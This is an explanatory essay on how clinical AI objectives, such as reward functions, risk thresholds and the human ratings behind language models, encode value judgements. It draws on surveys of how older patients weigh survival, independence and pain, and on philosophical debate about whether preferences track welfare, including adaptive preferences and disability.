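# Aggregating Different Patients' Preferences into the Objectives of Clinical AI Systems

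## What is a clinical AI system's objective, and where do values enter it?

A clinical AI system is a computer program that supports decisions about patients' care. Some recommend treatments, some rank people who need the same scarce resource, and some answer medical questions in ordinary language. Before a program can search for a better result, its designers have to decide what counts as better. They choose a quantity for the system to maximize or minimize, and this quantity is the system's objective.

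Patients with the same illness often want different results. One wants to live as long as possible, and another would accept a shorter life to keep walking and living at home. An objective that covers both has to give weight to both length of life and independence, and at least one patient may find the balance wrong.

### Probability and utility

Decision analysis, which physicians began to apply to medicine in the 1950s, distinguishes the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number that represents how strongly a person prefers that outcome. Hospital records are a good source of probabilities but a poor source of utilities, because they contain little about how much surviving or going home mattered to each patient. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, argue that the recent successes of medical AI have come largely without explicit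 treatment of utilities.

An invented case shows how the two combine. A woman with a serious heart condition can have an operation or take tablets. With the operation, she has an 80% chance of being alive in three years and a 50% chance of living independently at that point. With the tablets, the chances are 70% and 65%. Her preference, meaning which option she ranks higher, depends on how much survival matters to her relative to independence, expressed as a numerical weight on each. If survival has a weight of 0.8 and independence 0.2, the operation scores 0.74 (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50) and the tablets score 0.69. With the same probabilities but weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the operation scores 0.62 and the tablets score 0.67, so she prefers the tablets.

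If a program did this sum for every patient and recommended the option with the higher score, the score would be its objective. The weights and probabilities would determine its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation. With the weights fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, it would recommend the operation to everyone with these probabilities, including people who would rather have the tablets.

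### Three kinds of system

Systems that recommend treatment over time are often built with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most points in total. In medicine, it usually learns from the records of past patients. The objective is a reward function, which assigns the points. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* describes a simple one. Each day, the program recommends either giving or withholding diuretics, drugs that drain excess fluid, for a breathless patient. The reward function adds 100 points if the patient is alive at the end of the stay, subtracts 100 if the patient dies, and assigns no points before then.

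Other systems score or match patients who compete for something scarce. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* applies the same technique to donor livers. While a patient waits, the program gains points when the patient's MELD score (a standard measure of how sick a liver patient is) falls and loses points when it rises. It also gains points for passing over donor organs that later failed or went unused. The designers wanted the points to reflect a clinician's view of the patient's condition.

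Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, learn from huge amounts of text and give advice in words. They usually have no explicit formula for a good medical outcome. Their tendencies come from that text and from later training in which people rate sample answers.

### The treatment threshold

Values enter even when a program only predicts a risk, because somebody then has to act on the prediction, and simple algebra shows that acting on it takes a value judgement. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their model as a comparison of expected utilities, found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results.

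Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. Let B be the benefit of needed treatment, or how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. Let H be the harm of needless treatment, or how much worse off a patient without the disease is for having had it. Treating everyone at risk p brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

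p = H / (H + B)

and treatment is the better choice at any risk above that.

Suppose one patient dreads a missed disease and can tolerate side effects, so her ratio of H to B is 1 to 9. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Another patient minds side effects more, so his ratio is 1 to 3 and his threshold is 25%. If both have a 15% risk, she should be treated and he should not, because treatment gives her an expected gain of 0.5 (0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1) and him an expected loss of 0.4. Any single cut-off would treat both or neither, which would be wrong for one of them.

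We can also use the formula to infer patients' values from their choices. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower risk. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

Choosing a threshold to minimise the number of wrong classifications involves a value judgement that is easy to overlook, because it treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) say this is rarely appropriate and give the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Counting deaths and severe complications, they put the harm of an unneeded intervention at 5 and the benefit of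 a needed one at 80, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or about 6%. Minimising errors in the same data would give a threshold of 31%. Lowering the threshold from 31% to 6% raises the share of cancers found from 88% to 98%, but it also raises the share of women without cancer whom the model flags from 15% to 39%. In the sample, 41% of the women had cancer, so for every 1,000 women the lower threshold finds roughly 41 more cancers and produces roughly 142 more false alarms.

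Expert bodies also disagree about the risk threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease. Two American heart associations lowered it in 2013, and a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised it.

When there is time to talk, Wynants and colleagues favour giving patients the risk estimate and letting them set their own thresholds. This leaves the judgement to the patient. However, emergency teams seldom have time for this discussion, and someone still has to choose which risk to estimate.

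### The outcome and its weights

The choice of outcome comes before the choice of threshold and can matter more. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program for treating sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. For each four-hour period, the AI Clinician recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions. Its reward was 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and minus 100 if not.

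The team then tested it on 79,073 admissions from other hospitals. Doctors there had given patients vasopressors 17% of the time, and the program's policy would have raised this to 30%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the program would have chosen, but this comparison cannot establish that the doses were the reason.

Under that reward, the system receives 100 points whether a patient walks home or survives but needs constant care, so its objective does not favour the first outcome over the second.

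Four years later the team changed the reward. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving almost nothing to a patient with very low blood pressure, and subtracted 30 points for each. The retrained program made such decisions at 18,929 of 984,269 time points in the records, compared with 20,079 for the original program and 21,489 for the doctors. The hazards came from experts and the medical literature, but the 30-point penalty is a weight the team chose by trial and error, based on how much it took to change the policy.

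Festor and colleagues describe the 2018 version as a proof of concept, not intended for use on real patients as it stood. Bedside trials have been small. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a passive evaluation in working intensive-care units, and the registry record for *AI Clinician XP2*, a real-time study with 64 planned participants, has not been updated since February 2023. Research on the method has continued, and in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used it to study when to start one vasopressor, vasopressin, with data on 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. But most AI models for intensive care are still being developed or validated, according to the review *From Protocols to Phenotypes*.

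*medR* (2026) still includes a survival-only reward, +100 for survival and −100 for death, among the standard rewards for both sepsis and mechanical ventilation. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this by using discharge summaries. A language model read the summaries and scored each patient's course from 1 to 5, and a second program learned a reward that reproduced the ordering. Agreement between actual treatment and the resulting policy was associated with lower mortality about as strongly as agreement with a survival-only policy was. It was more strongly associated than the survival-only policy with days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock. These are associations in old records, so they cannot show that patients would do better under the new policy.

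The five-point scale reflects value judgments. It ranks every survivor, even one in a near-terminal state, above everyone who died, and it ranks death after a long decline despite treatment above a rapid and perhaps avoidable death. The second ranking makes sense as a judgment of the quality of care, but a patient who fears a slow death on machines more than a quick one might well reverse it. Three clinicians checked 150 of the scores and agreed closely with the language model and with one another, but professionals would find this scale natural, so their agreement doesn't show that patients would rank the outcomes the same way.

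Choosing accuracy as the objective still involves a value judgment. Yu and colleagues give the example of an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test, which doctors use in deciding who is eligible for a kidney transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for Black patients because this brought the estimate closer to direct measurements. Hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility. A national task force then recommended an equation without race, which balanced accuracy against fairness.

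### The raters and the instructions

With language models, values also enter through the people who judge the answers. Yu and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, for which only about 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. In their view, the question of which values a model encodes becomes one of whose values it encodes. Users can then steer the model further by telling it what role to play.

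Their main example is a 14-year-old boy who has always been short and is at the 10th percentile of height for his age. His growth-hormone level is 8 nanograms per millilitre, below the usual US cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 used in many other countries. Doctors have found no cause for his short height. A specialist might weigh two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, against a height gain that could be zero. The boy might think even two centimetres would be worth it.

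Yu and colleagues gave this case to GPT-4 three times, each time in a different role. As the boy's doctor, it wrote a letter urging the insurer to pay for treatment soon. As the insurer, it wrote a refusal. As the parents, it wrote a kind letter telling their son that he did not need the injections. The boy's bones were as mature as a 15-year-old's, which the doctor's letter treated as a sign that time was running out and the insurer's letter treated as a sign that he was growing normally.

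In this demonstration, the instructions for the doctor and the parents specified which side to take, so those two letters mainly show that the model could follow instructions. The insurer's instruction left the answer open, and the role alone was enough to produce a refusal. A patient would have trouble noticing the role's influence. AMIA's *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, the abstract of a panel at a medical informatics association, points out that people who see a doctor assume the doctor is trying to maximise the patient's utilities.

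### One patient's decision or one rule for everyone

The growth-hormone decision is about one boy. Cost aside, a system could recommend the injections to him and advise another boy with identical test results against them, and neither would be worse off because the other got different advice. The same is true of the biopsy and the choice between an operation and tablets. It is also true of much of sepsis treatment, even though the AI Clinician was given the same objective for all patients.

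Two patients who need the same donor liver cannot each have their own rule about who comes first, because only one can receive it. Isaac Kohane, a co-author of the growth-hormone example, tested three language models on a similar problem using 200 pairs of simulated patients. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that he acted as a "one-person expert panel", deciding which patient in each pair should have priority, and compared the models' choices with his own. The models agreed with him in the easy cases but much less when both patients had urgent needs. Because the standard was one doctor's judgement, the result doesn't show who was right in the hard cases.

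Any rule for such choices needs a shared objective, meaning one objective for many patients with different preferences. Someone has to decide whose preferences to include and how to combine them. For a decision that affects only one patient, a shared objective is convenient but not necessary, and a designer can ask whether that patient's own weights would work better.

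## Why do patients want different things from the same treatment?

Giving each patient separate weights is worthwhile only if the weights differ enough to change patients' choices. Surveys of older people suggest that they do, though the share who put survival first varies widely with who answers and how researchers ask.

### Two groups in a Dutch survey

*What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* (Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues, 2025) reports a discrete choice experiment, a survey that uses people's repeated choices between described options to estimate how much each feature of an option matters to them. The participants were 333 visitors to a national fair for people over 50 in Utrecht. They imagined having a life-threatening illness and made six choices, each between two treatments. The treatments differed in how long the patient would live (six months,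 two years or five years), how independent the patient would be, how much pain and memory trouble would follow, and how much the treatment would cost society.

The team used a statistical model to estimate coefficients from these choices. Each coefficient is the weight of one feature compared with a reference level, positive if the feature makes a treatment more attractive and negative if less attractive. Across all respondents, living in a nursing home had the largest effect, at −1.19 compared with staying as independent as possible. Severe memory problems had a coefficient of −1.16, and severe pain had one of −0.82. Living two years instead of six months had a smaller effect, at +0.46. Mild pain and mild memory problems made no detectable difference.

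Those figures are averages over people who may disagree, so the team also used a model to group respondents with similar preferences, based on their answers. The team settled on two of these groups, called latent classes, containing 22.4% and 77.6% of respondents.

| Outcome | Smaller group (22.4%) | Larger group (77.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Living 2 years instead of 6 months | +1.62 | +0.32 |
| Depending on others for care | −1.63 | −0.83 |
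| Living in a nursing home | −0.96 | −1.50 |
| Severe pain or physical complaints | −3.03 | −0.62 |

Comparing coefficients within a column is safer than comparing them across columns, because coefficients also grow when a group answers more consistently. The smaller group gives more weight to the extra year and a half of life than to living in a nursing home, while the larger group gives the nursing home more than four times the weight of the extra time. If a treatment led to both, members of the two groups would tend to make opposite choices.

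The smaller group minded severe pain almost twice as much as they valued the extra life expectancy, so Hanewinkel and colleagues are only partly right to describe them as putting life expectancy first and accepting losses elsewhere to get it. The estimates for this group are also uncertain, because it corresponds to about 75 people. Its nursing-home coefficient falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.058), so the true effect could be close to zero. The respondents were volunteers, perhaps more interested in health than most people their age, and 77% had no particular illness in mind when they answered.

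The oddest result is that, in the model for all respondents, living five years had no clear advantage over living six months, although living two years did. Hardly anyone can be indifferent between six months and five years if everything else is equal. The researchers suggest, partly from participants' comments, that people doubted the quality of the later years. If so, respondents added their own assumptions to the options, and the survival coefficients don't measure the value of time alone.

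### Different surveys, different majorities

Other researchers have asked people directly what matters most to them, often with the Outcome Prioritization Tool, which the American geriatrician Terri Fried and her colleagues developed. Respondents score four outcomes from 0 to 100: staying alive, maintaining independence, reducing pain and reducing other symptoms. They can't give two outcomes the same score, so they have to rank one first.

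A 2020 review by Sathanapally, Sidhu and colleagues, *Priorities of patients with multimorbidity and of clinicians*, reports the results of Fried's largest early study, published in 2011. Of 357 older volunteers at American senior centres and an assisted-living facility, 76% put independence first and 11% put staying alive first. In a second study by her team, of 81 people with high blood pressure and a risk of falls, 42% put independence first and 27% put staying alive first.

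A geriatric clinic in Groningen used the tool with patients who faced a real choice, for example about cancer treatment or a new heart valve. Of the 223 who gave a single top priority, 55.2% put independence first and 21.1% put longer life first. The clinic saw 350 patients in total, and staff had not been able to use the tool with most of the others.

In England the order was reversed. *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions* (Sathanapally, Chudasama and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an online version sent to people aged 45 or over with at least two long-term conditions. Of the 2,454 who replied, only 884 (36%) scored all four outcomes without a tie. Among those 884, 44% put staying alive first and 33% put independence first. Among all respondents, the median score was 98 for staying alive, 97 for independence and 92 for reducing pain. Many people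 apparently wanted all of the outcomes, and no one was present to explain that they had to choose between them.

van der Klei, Drewes and colleagues (2024), in *Older people's goals of care in relation to frailty status*, took a different approach with 1,278 people aged 70 or over in the Netherlands, in a study known as COOP. Respondents imagined being acutely or severely ill and rated seven goals one at a time. Avoiding a nursing home was very important to 87% of them and staying independent to 84%, but extending life was very important to only 31%. When they had to name a single goal, 51% chose preserving their quality of life, which isn't among the four options in Fried's tool.

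Age explains some of the gap between these results. The English respondents had a mean age of 64, while half of the Groningen patients were older than 78. Within the English survey, the over-65s leaned more towards independence. That survey also ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, when survival may have been on people's minds. Respondents who recalled their priorities from before the pandemic still put staying alive ahead, but only by 38% to 34%. Some of them were recalling how they had felt more than a year earlier.

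Patients' answers also depend on how the question is asked, and the best evidence comes from people who answered several versions. In *Outcome prioritization and preferences among older adults with cancer starting chemotherapy*, Soto-Perez-de-Celis, Dale and colleagues gave 219 patients aged 65 to 88 three questionnaires. On one, 60.7% ranked survival above independence and relief of symptoms. On another, 53.4% of the same patients disagreed that living as long as possible mattered most whatever their quality of life, and 82.2% agreed that keeping their ability to think mattered more than living as long as possible.

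A patient can hold all of these views at once. The first questionnaire covered survival without any trade-off, and the second included a trade-off that most patients would not accept. The 60.7% is therefore poor evidence for a heavy weight on survival in a system's objective, because a weight has to represent how much of one outcome a person would give up for another.

### Family and present health

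People disagree even when they answer the same survey questions in the same format, partly because they have different things to live for. In the study *Assessing what matters most in older emergency department patients*, staff asked patients what mattered most to them, and 1,349 answered. Medical concerns such as getting a diagnosis came first for 37.4%, relationships for 22.0% and keeping their abilities for 19.9%. One patient wanted to go home to look after a dog, and another was worried about his wife.

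Professionals can miss the personal reasons behind a patient's choice. *Kidney transplantation or dialysis in older adults* describes interviews in which only patients brought up their duties as carers, the burden on relatives and the freedom to do what they wanted. Professionals said they valued personal goals but found them hard to define or measure, and relied mainly on medical outcomes when the decision came.

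The treatment with the longest survival isn't always the best choice for a patient who has someone to care for. Seghers, Wiersma and colleagues (2022), in *Patient Preferences for Treatment Outcomes in Oncology*, give the example of a patient with advanced cancer who says that living longer matters most, but doesn't explain that the reason is to look after an ailing partner. Intensive chemotherapy might prolong this patient's life but leave them too weak to provide that care. Another patient might give the same answer because they hope to meet a grandchild, and accept the side effects.

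Statistical evidence about family is more limited. In *Quality or quantity of life?*, Aleixo, Ani and Sedhom (2025) asked 181 newly diagnosed cancer patients aged 65 or over whether quality of life mattered more to them than living longer. Widowed patients made up 40% of those who put quality of life alone first and 18% of the rest. But married and unmarried patients hardly differed after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics. Marital status is also a crude indicator of whether anyone depends on a patient.

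Current health has a clearer influence, mostly through symptoms. In the English survey, people with chronic pain or a musculoskeletal condition had 1.65 times the odds of putting pain relief first. In *The role of comorbidity and frailty*, Ravelli, Trevisan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 659 people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) in five European countries. Those with three or more other illnesses were more likely to want pain relief, and those who were also frail gave less importance to social and leisure activities.

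Patients' priorities also depend on whether a cure is possible. Seghers and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of cancer priorities, covering 4,374 patients. When treatment aimed at a cure, patients most often gave high priority to shrinking the tumour and to time without the disease returning or growing. When a cure was not possible, they most often gave high priority to quality of life and overall survival.

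Frailty, a reduced capacity to recover from illness or injury, affects patients' goals less than one might expect. Van der Klei and colleagues had predicted that frail people would care less about living longer. Extending life was unimportant to 54% of severely frail respondents, compared with 38% of fit ones, but frail respondents rated all seven goals somewhat lower. The goals most often rated very important were the same in every group. Some people adapt to disability and come to mind it less, which raises a separate question about whether their earlier or later preferences are the better guide.

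### Work and the loss of a voice

A treatment can take away an ability that someone's work or place in a family depends on. The classic example is cancer of the larynx, or voice box. In 1981, about 60% of patients with one form of the disease survived three years if their larynx was removed, but they lost normal speech. Radiation preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30% to 40% of patients lived that long.

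McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, interviewed 12 firefighters and 25 business executives, all healthy, about how they valued length of life and their voices. The researchers used expected utility to work out which treatment for laryngeal cancer suited each person's values. To keep their voices, about 20% would choose radiation over surgery and accept a chance of surviving three years that was 20 to 30 percentage points lower. A program that maximised three-year survival would recommend surgery to all 37, which would be wrong for seven or eight of them.

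In *Speech and Survival*, a letter about the study, Wise, Fried and colleagues objected that none of the volunteers had the disease. The objection is serious because a healthy executive may misjudge both life without a voice and the fear of dying. But *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, a later study of laryngectomy patients, found a similar figure, with 20% willing to give up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life. The two studies asked different questions, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but the minority willing to give up some survival doesn't seem to be a product of interviewing healthy people.

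McNeil's sample was too small to show whether people whose jobs depend on speech care more about losing it. Other surveys show that work matters. Ravelli and colleagues' respondents had a median age of 72, yet the ability to work was among the outcomes they chose most often. In the English survey, the odds of putting pain relief first were 2.4 times as high for unemployed people as for working people, while the odds of putting survival first were only 0.4 times as high. Unemployment may not be the cause, since severe symptoms can both force people out of work and make relief more urgent.

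### Risk and the future

Two patients can rank outcomes the same way and still disagree about a gamble. Suppose one treatment gives two years of life for certain, while another gives an even chance of five years or immediate death. The second averages 2.5 years, so someone who values every year equally should take it. But many people value the first years more than later ones. If the value of survival grows with the square root of its length, the certain two years are worth 1.41 and the gamble is worth 1.12 on average (0.5 × 2.24), so a patient with these values would prefer the first treatment.

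Neither patient is mistaken. An objective that rewards only survival for a fixed period, such as the AI Clinician's 90 days, cannot represent the difference in what they want.

Real patients differ over risk, although the evidence here is slight. In an Australian study in the 2020 review, which had only 15 participants, 80% would refuse a medicine for joint pain if it raised their risk of a heart attack by 10%. The other 20% may have accepted the risk because their joints were worse.

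Patients also differ in how they weigh the present against the future. In one questionnaire, Soto-Perez-de-Celis and colleagues asked patients about the importance of quality of life today compared with one or five years ahead. Half of the patients gave the two equal importance. Such differences matter for chemotherapy, which often brings months of sickness now in exchange for a benefit later.

### Belief and experience of illness

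Religion can determine whether a patient accepts a treatment. Jehovah's Witnesses commonly refuse blood transfusions, even when they may die without one. Religion can also shape smaller preferences, as when an emergency patient wanted the examination finished in time for evening prayer.

Surveys have found little evidence that religion or culture affects patients' broad priorities, but they were not well suited to detecting such an effect. Sathanapally and colleagues found no significant difference between ethnic groups in England, yet only 47 of the 884 people who ranked the outcomes were not white, and the questionnaire was available only in English. Aleixo and colleagues recorded about the same share of spiritual patients among those who put quality of life alone first (70%) as among the rest (71%). However, classifying patients only as spiritual or not groups together people whose beliefs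 could lead them to opposite decisions.

There is better evidence that patients' experience of illness shapes what they want from treatment. In their 2020 review, Sathanapally and colleagues concluded that patients set priorities mainly by how their illnesses had affected their lives, while clinicians concentrated on long-term risks. One patient said diverticulitis, a bowel condition, affected their life more than anything else because it made leaving the house unpredictable, though they said it was not an important medical issue. Another worried most about high blood pressure because it gives no warning.

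A German study in the same review compared how 123 older patients and their doctors ranked the patients' health problems. The best predictor of a patient calling a problem important was its emotional effect on them, while the best predictor for doctors was a poor prognosis.

### Guessing from age, sex and education

In the surveys, a patient's age, sex and education are too weak a guide to these preferences for a system to fill in the weights without asking. Men made up 36% of Hanewinkel and colleagues' smaller group, which gave more weight to survival, and 28% of the larger group. These figures imply that about 27% of men and 20% of women belong to the smaller group, so the larger group is the best guess for a patient of either sex.

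The team also tested for four specific differences, such as whether older and younger respondents felt differently about nursing homes, but none were significant. These tests didn't cover length of life, so we can't tell from this study whether age affects how much people value survival.

Sex made more difference among the cancer patients Aleixo and colleagues studied, with 52% of women and 33% of men putting quality of life alone first. Even so, guessing that every woman and no man did this would have been right for 104 of the 181 patients, compared with 99 for guessing that nobody did.

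Age was little better at predicting what people put first in the English survey. The odds of putting independence first were 1.55 times as high among people aged 65 or over as among younger people. Since 33% of all respondents put it first, this works out to roughly 38% of the older group and 29% of the younger one, so most people in both groups put something else first.

Education had a larger effect in England, where people with a higher education had more than twice the odds of choosing independence compared with those with no qualifications. At the Dutch fair, however, highly educated people were more common in the group that gave more weight to survival. The Dutch difference is small and may be due to chance, but a designer who used the English pattern to predict preferences in Utrecht would have predicted the wrong direction.

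These surveys recorded only a few facts about each person, so other facts may predict preferences better. Doctors know far more about their patients, but they often misjudge what their patients want too. In the laryngectomy study, 46% of health professionals thought their patients would trade life expectancy for their voice or quality of life, more than twice the share of patients who said they would. In two studies from the 2020 review, agreement between patients' and doctors' priorities was 0.18 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

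Treatment records may not reveal patients' preferences either. The ASCO Post's *Treatment modifications and outcomes for older adults with advanced cancer* describes an analysis of a trial in people aged 70 or over with incurable cancer, which found that changes to treatment did not differ between patients who preferred quality of life and those who preferred longer survival. A program trained on such records would have little chance of working out which of the two a patient preferred.

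Group figures can still help a designer decide which outcomes to ask about, and they show that a survival-only objective would suit many patients poorly. Using them to fill in an individual's weights is riskier. An 80-year-old woman who wants every possible month would get a recommendation for gentler treatment because other women her age tend to prefer it. Unless somebody asked her, nothing in her record would reveal the mistake.

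## Is what a patient prefers the same as what is good for the patient?

Asking the 80-year-old woman would reveal which treatment she prefers. Whether that treatment would be good for her is a further question. A designer who builds patients' answers into an objective usually relies on an argument with three steps:

1. A patient's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, consists in the satisfaction of her preferences, or her preferences are the best available sign of it.
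2. Clinicians or researchers can find out what she prefers.
3. So the system should satisfy her preferences as far as possible.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a form of the view that getting what one prefers is itself what makes one better off, even if it brings no feeling of satisfaction. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend only the weaker claim that preferences are reliable evidence of welfare when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. A patient may fail the first condition by choosing for her family's sake, or the second by misunderstanding what a treatment does.

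### Longer life or walking

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

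The theories can conflict, as they do for an invented patient, Ruth, who has a tumour near her spine. An operation would give her about six more years, but she would never walk again. Drugs would give her about four years, and she would still be able to walk. Suppose a year in which she can walk feels like 8 out of 10. Four such years total 32, so a hedonist should favour the operation if her six years in a wheelchair would average more than 5.3 (32 ÷ 6). Ruth expects them to feel like 4, for a total of 24, so she prefers the drugs. If they would really feel like 7, the operation's total is 42, and she prefers the option that is worse for her by the hedonist's measure.

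A desire theorist would want to know whether Ruth would still choose the drugs if she knew this. She might, perhaps because she has walked in the hills all her life and wants to go on doing so even at some cost in happiness. The drugs would then be better for her on this view. On an objective list theory, two more years of friendship and learning count in favour of the operation, the loss of some activities counts against it, and her own ranking does not settle which matters more.

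Only a desire theory supports the strong version of the claim about welfare. The weak version, that preferences are evidence of welfare, is compatible with all three theories, because people generally know something about what they enjoy and what makes their lives worthwhile. But if preferences are only evidence, other evidence can outweigh them.

### Different values or different circumstances

Patients can make opposite choices without disagreeing about welfare. Two grandfathers facing Ruth's choice might both want, above all, to spend time with their grandchildren. One lives on the ground floor in the same street as the children, and the other lives across town on the third floor of a building with no lift. The operation may suit the first man, but the second may see more of the children if he declines it and can still manage the stairs. Hausman (2012), in *Health, well-being, and measuring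 the burden of disease*, quotes similar examples from the philosopher John Broome, who points out that asthma is less bad for people in good housing and blindness less bad for people with internet access.

A system could serve both grandfathers with one objective if it knew about their homes. The same objective would not serve both Ruth and a neighbour in an identical flat who thinks walking matters little compared with two more years of life. They disagree about what makes a life good, so the system would need to weight walking and longer life differently for each of them.

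A designer who treats every difference between patients' preferences as a difference in values will miss some ways to help them. The man on the third floor might choose the operation if he could move to a building with a lift, but a system that recorded only his preference for the drugs would never suggest moving.

### Preferences based on mistakes

Ruth may prefer the drugs because she wrongly believes that people in wheelchairs cannot live alone. The usual reply is to count only better-informed preferences. Fumagalli distinguishes a person's actual preferences from those she forms with accurate information and careful judgement (informed preferences) and those she would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning ability (ideal preferences). He thinks only informed preferences can support a theory of welfare. Other philosophers have criticised ideal preferences on the grounds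 that a fully informed Ruth would be so unlike the real one that it is unclear why her wishes should count.

Someone still has to decide how much information is enough. Critics say this brings back a judgement about what is good for people, which the appeal to preferences was meant to avoid. Fumagalli answers that information comes in degrees and that the right amount can vary with the person and the choice. This is a fair answer for a doctor, who can correct Ruth's belief about living alone without any theory of welfare. It helps a programmer less, because a programmer has to write a rule for which facts to present. *Are preferences over health states informed?* notes that it is still unclear what people should know about a health state before valuing it, or how to test whether they know it.

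More information will not help when a preference isn't about the patient's own good. Ruth might choose the drugs to spare her daughter years of lifting and washing her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "welfare preferences" for preferences about a person's own welfare alone, and warns that the preferences a system's designers collect may not be of this kind. If Ruth's doctor asks which treatment she wants, her answer will reflect her concern for her daughter. A system that treats her answer as a measure of her own welfare will misread it, though following her choice may still be right.

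### Preferences that shrink to fit

People who cannot have something sometimes stop wanting it. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Jon Elster took his model from the fable of the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He objected to how such preferences form, through a process the person neither controls nor notices. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen also consider what the person ends up preferring, and count a preference as adaptive when limited options have led someone to favour something worse. A woman who has been stuck indoors for years may say she no longer cares about going out. On either account, her saying so is poor evidence that staying in is good for her.

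The idea of adaptive preferences becomes contentious when people apply it to disability. If a man who lost the use of his legs says five years later that his life is good, a sceptic can reply that he has lowered his expectations. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who discusses this problem in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and her later book *The Minority Body*, objects that this reply assumes what it needs to prove. We can't call his contentment adaptive in Nussbaum and Sen's sense without an independent reason to think that disability is worse. Elster's test doesn't need that assumption, but it excludes too many preferences, because few form in a fully rational way.

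Barnes goes further and argues that physical disability is a "mere difference" that does not by itself make life worse, although prejudice and physical barriers may. Her point about the burden of proof holds even if that view is wrong.

Begon distinguishes two reasons a sceptic might distrust adaptive preferences. They can be a bad guide to what is good for the person, or to what society owes them. A wheelchair user who no longer minds that the local bus has no ramp may be right that his life is going well. His contentment can count in his treatment decisions, but it is not a reason for the bus company to leave out the ramp.

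### Life with a disability, imagined and lived

Outsiders tend to underestimate disabled people's quality of life, which is a good reason to hesitate before overruling them. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of emergency staff thought it would be that good. Not Dead Yet, a disability group that campaigns against assisted suicide, compiled those figures and had a reason to choose striking ones.

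Later evidence makes the paradox smaller but doesn't remove it. *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025), by the philosopher Avram Hiller, summarises his review of the research. Disabled people have significantly lower well-being on average than others, but it is typically still good. Prejudice explains part of the gap, though chronic pain and poor sleep also contribute heavily in conditions such as spinal cord injury. Adults with some conditions present from birth, including cerebral palsy, have about the same well-being as other people. When people become disabled later in life, their well-being usually falls steeply in the early years and then partly recovers.

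Griffith University's *How quality of life changes over time for Australians with disability* reports that the disability paradox did "not really" hold up in long-term data, because people with fewer or milder disabilities had better health-related quality of life. This is weaker evidence against the paradox than it looks, because questionnaires on health-related quality of life usually cover physical abilities, so a disability lowers the score partly by definition. A group can also score below average while most of its members rate their lives as good.

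The early drop in well-being matters a great deal to patients with limited time, and evidence that people adapt is a weak argument for a treatment if the patient may die before adapting. Suppose each of Ruth's first two years in a wheelchair would feel like a 4 and each later year like a 7. Six years would total 36, which is still more than the 32 for the drugs. If the operation gave her only five years, the total would be 29 and the drugs would be better.

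Averages also hide how widely experiences vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) compares two life-saving procedures. One leaves every patient with moderately restricted movement in their limbs. The other leaves 98% of patients no worse off, or slightly better off, but leaves 2% with total paralysis and severe chronic pain. The average harm could be about the same, but patients with different attitudes to risk could reasonably choose different procedures.

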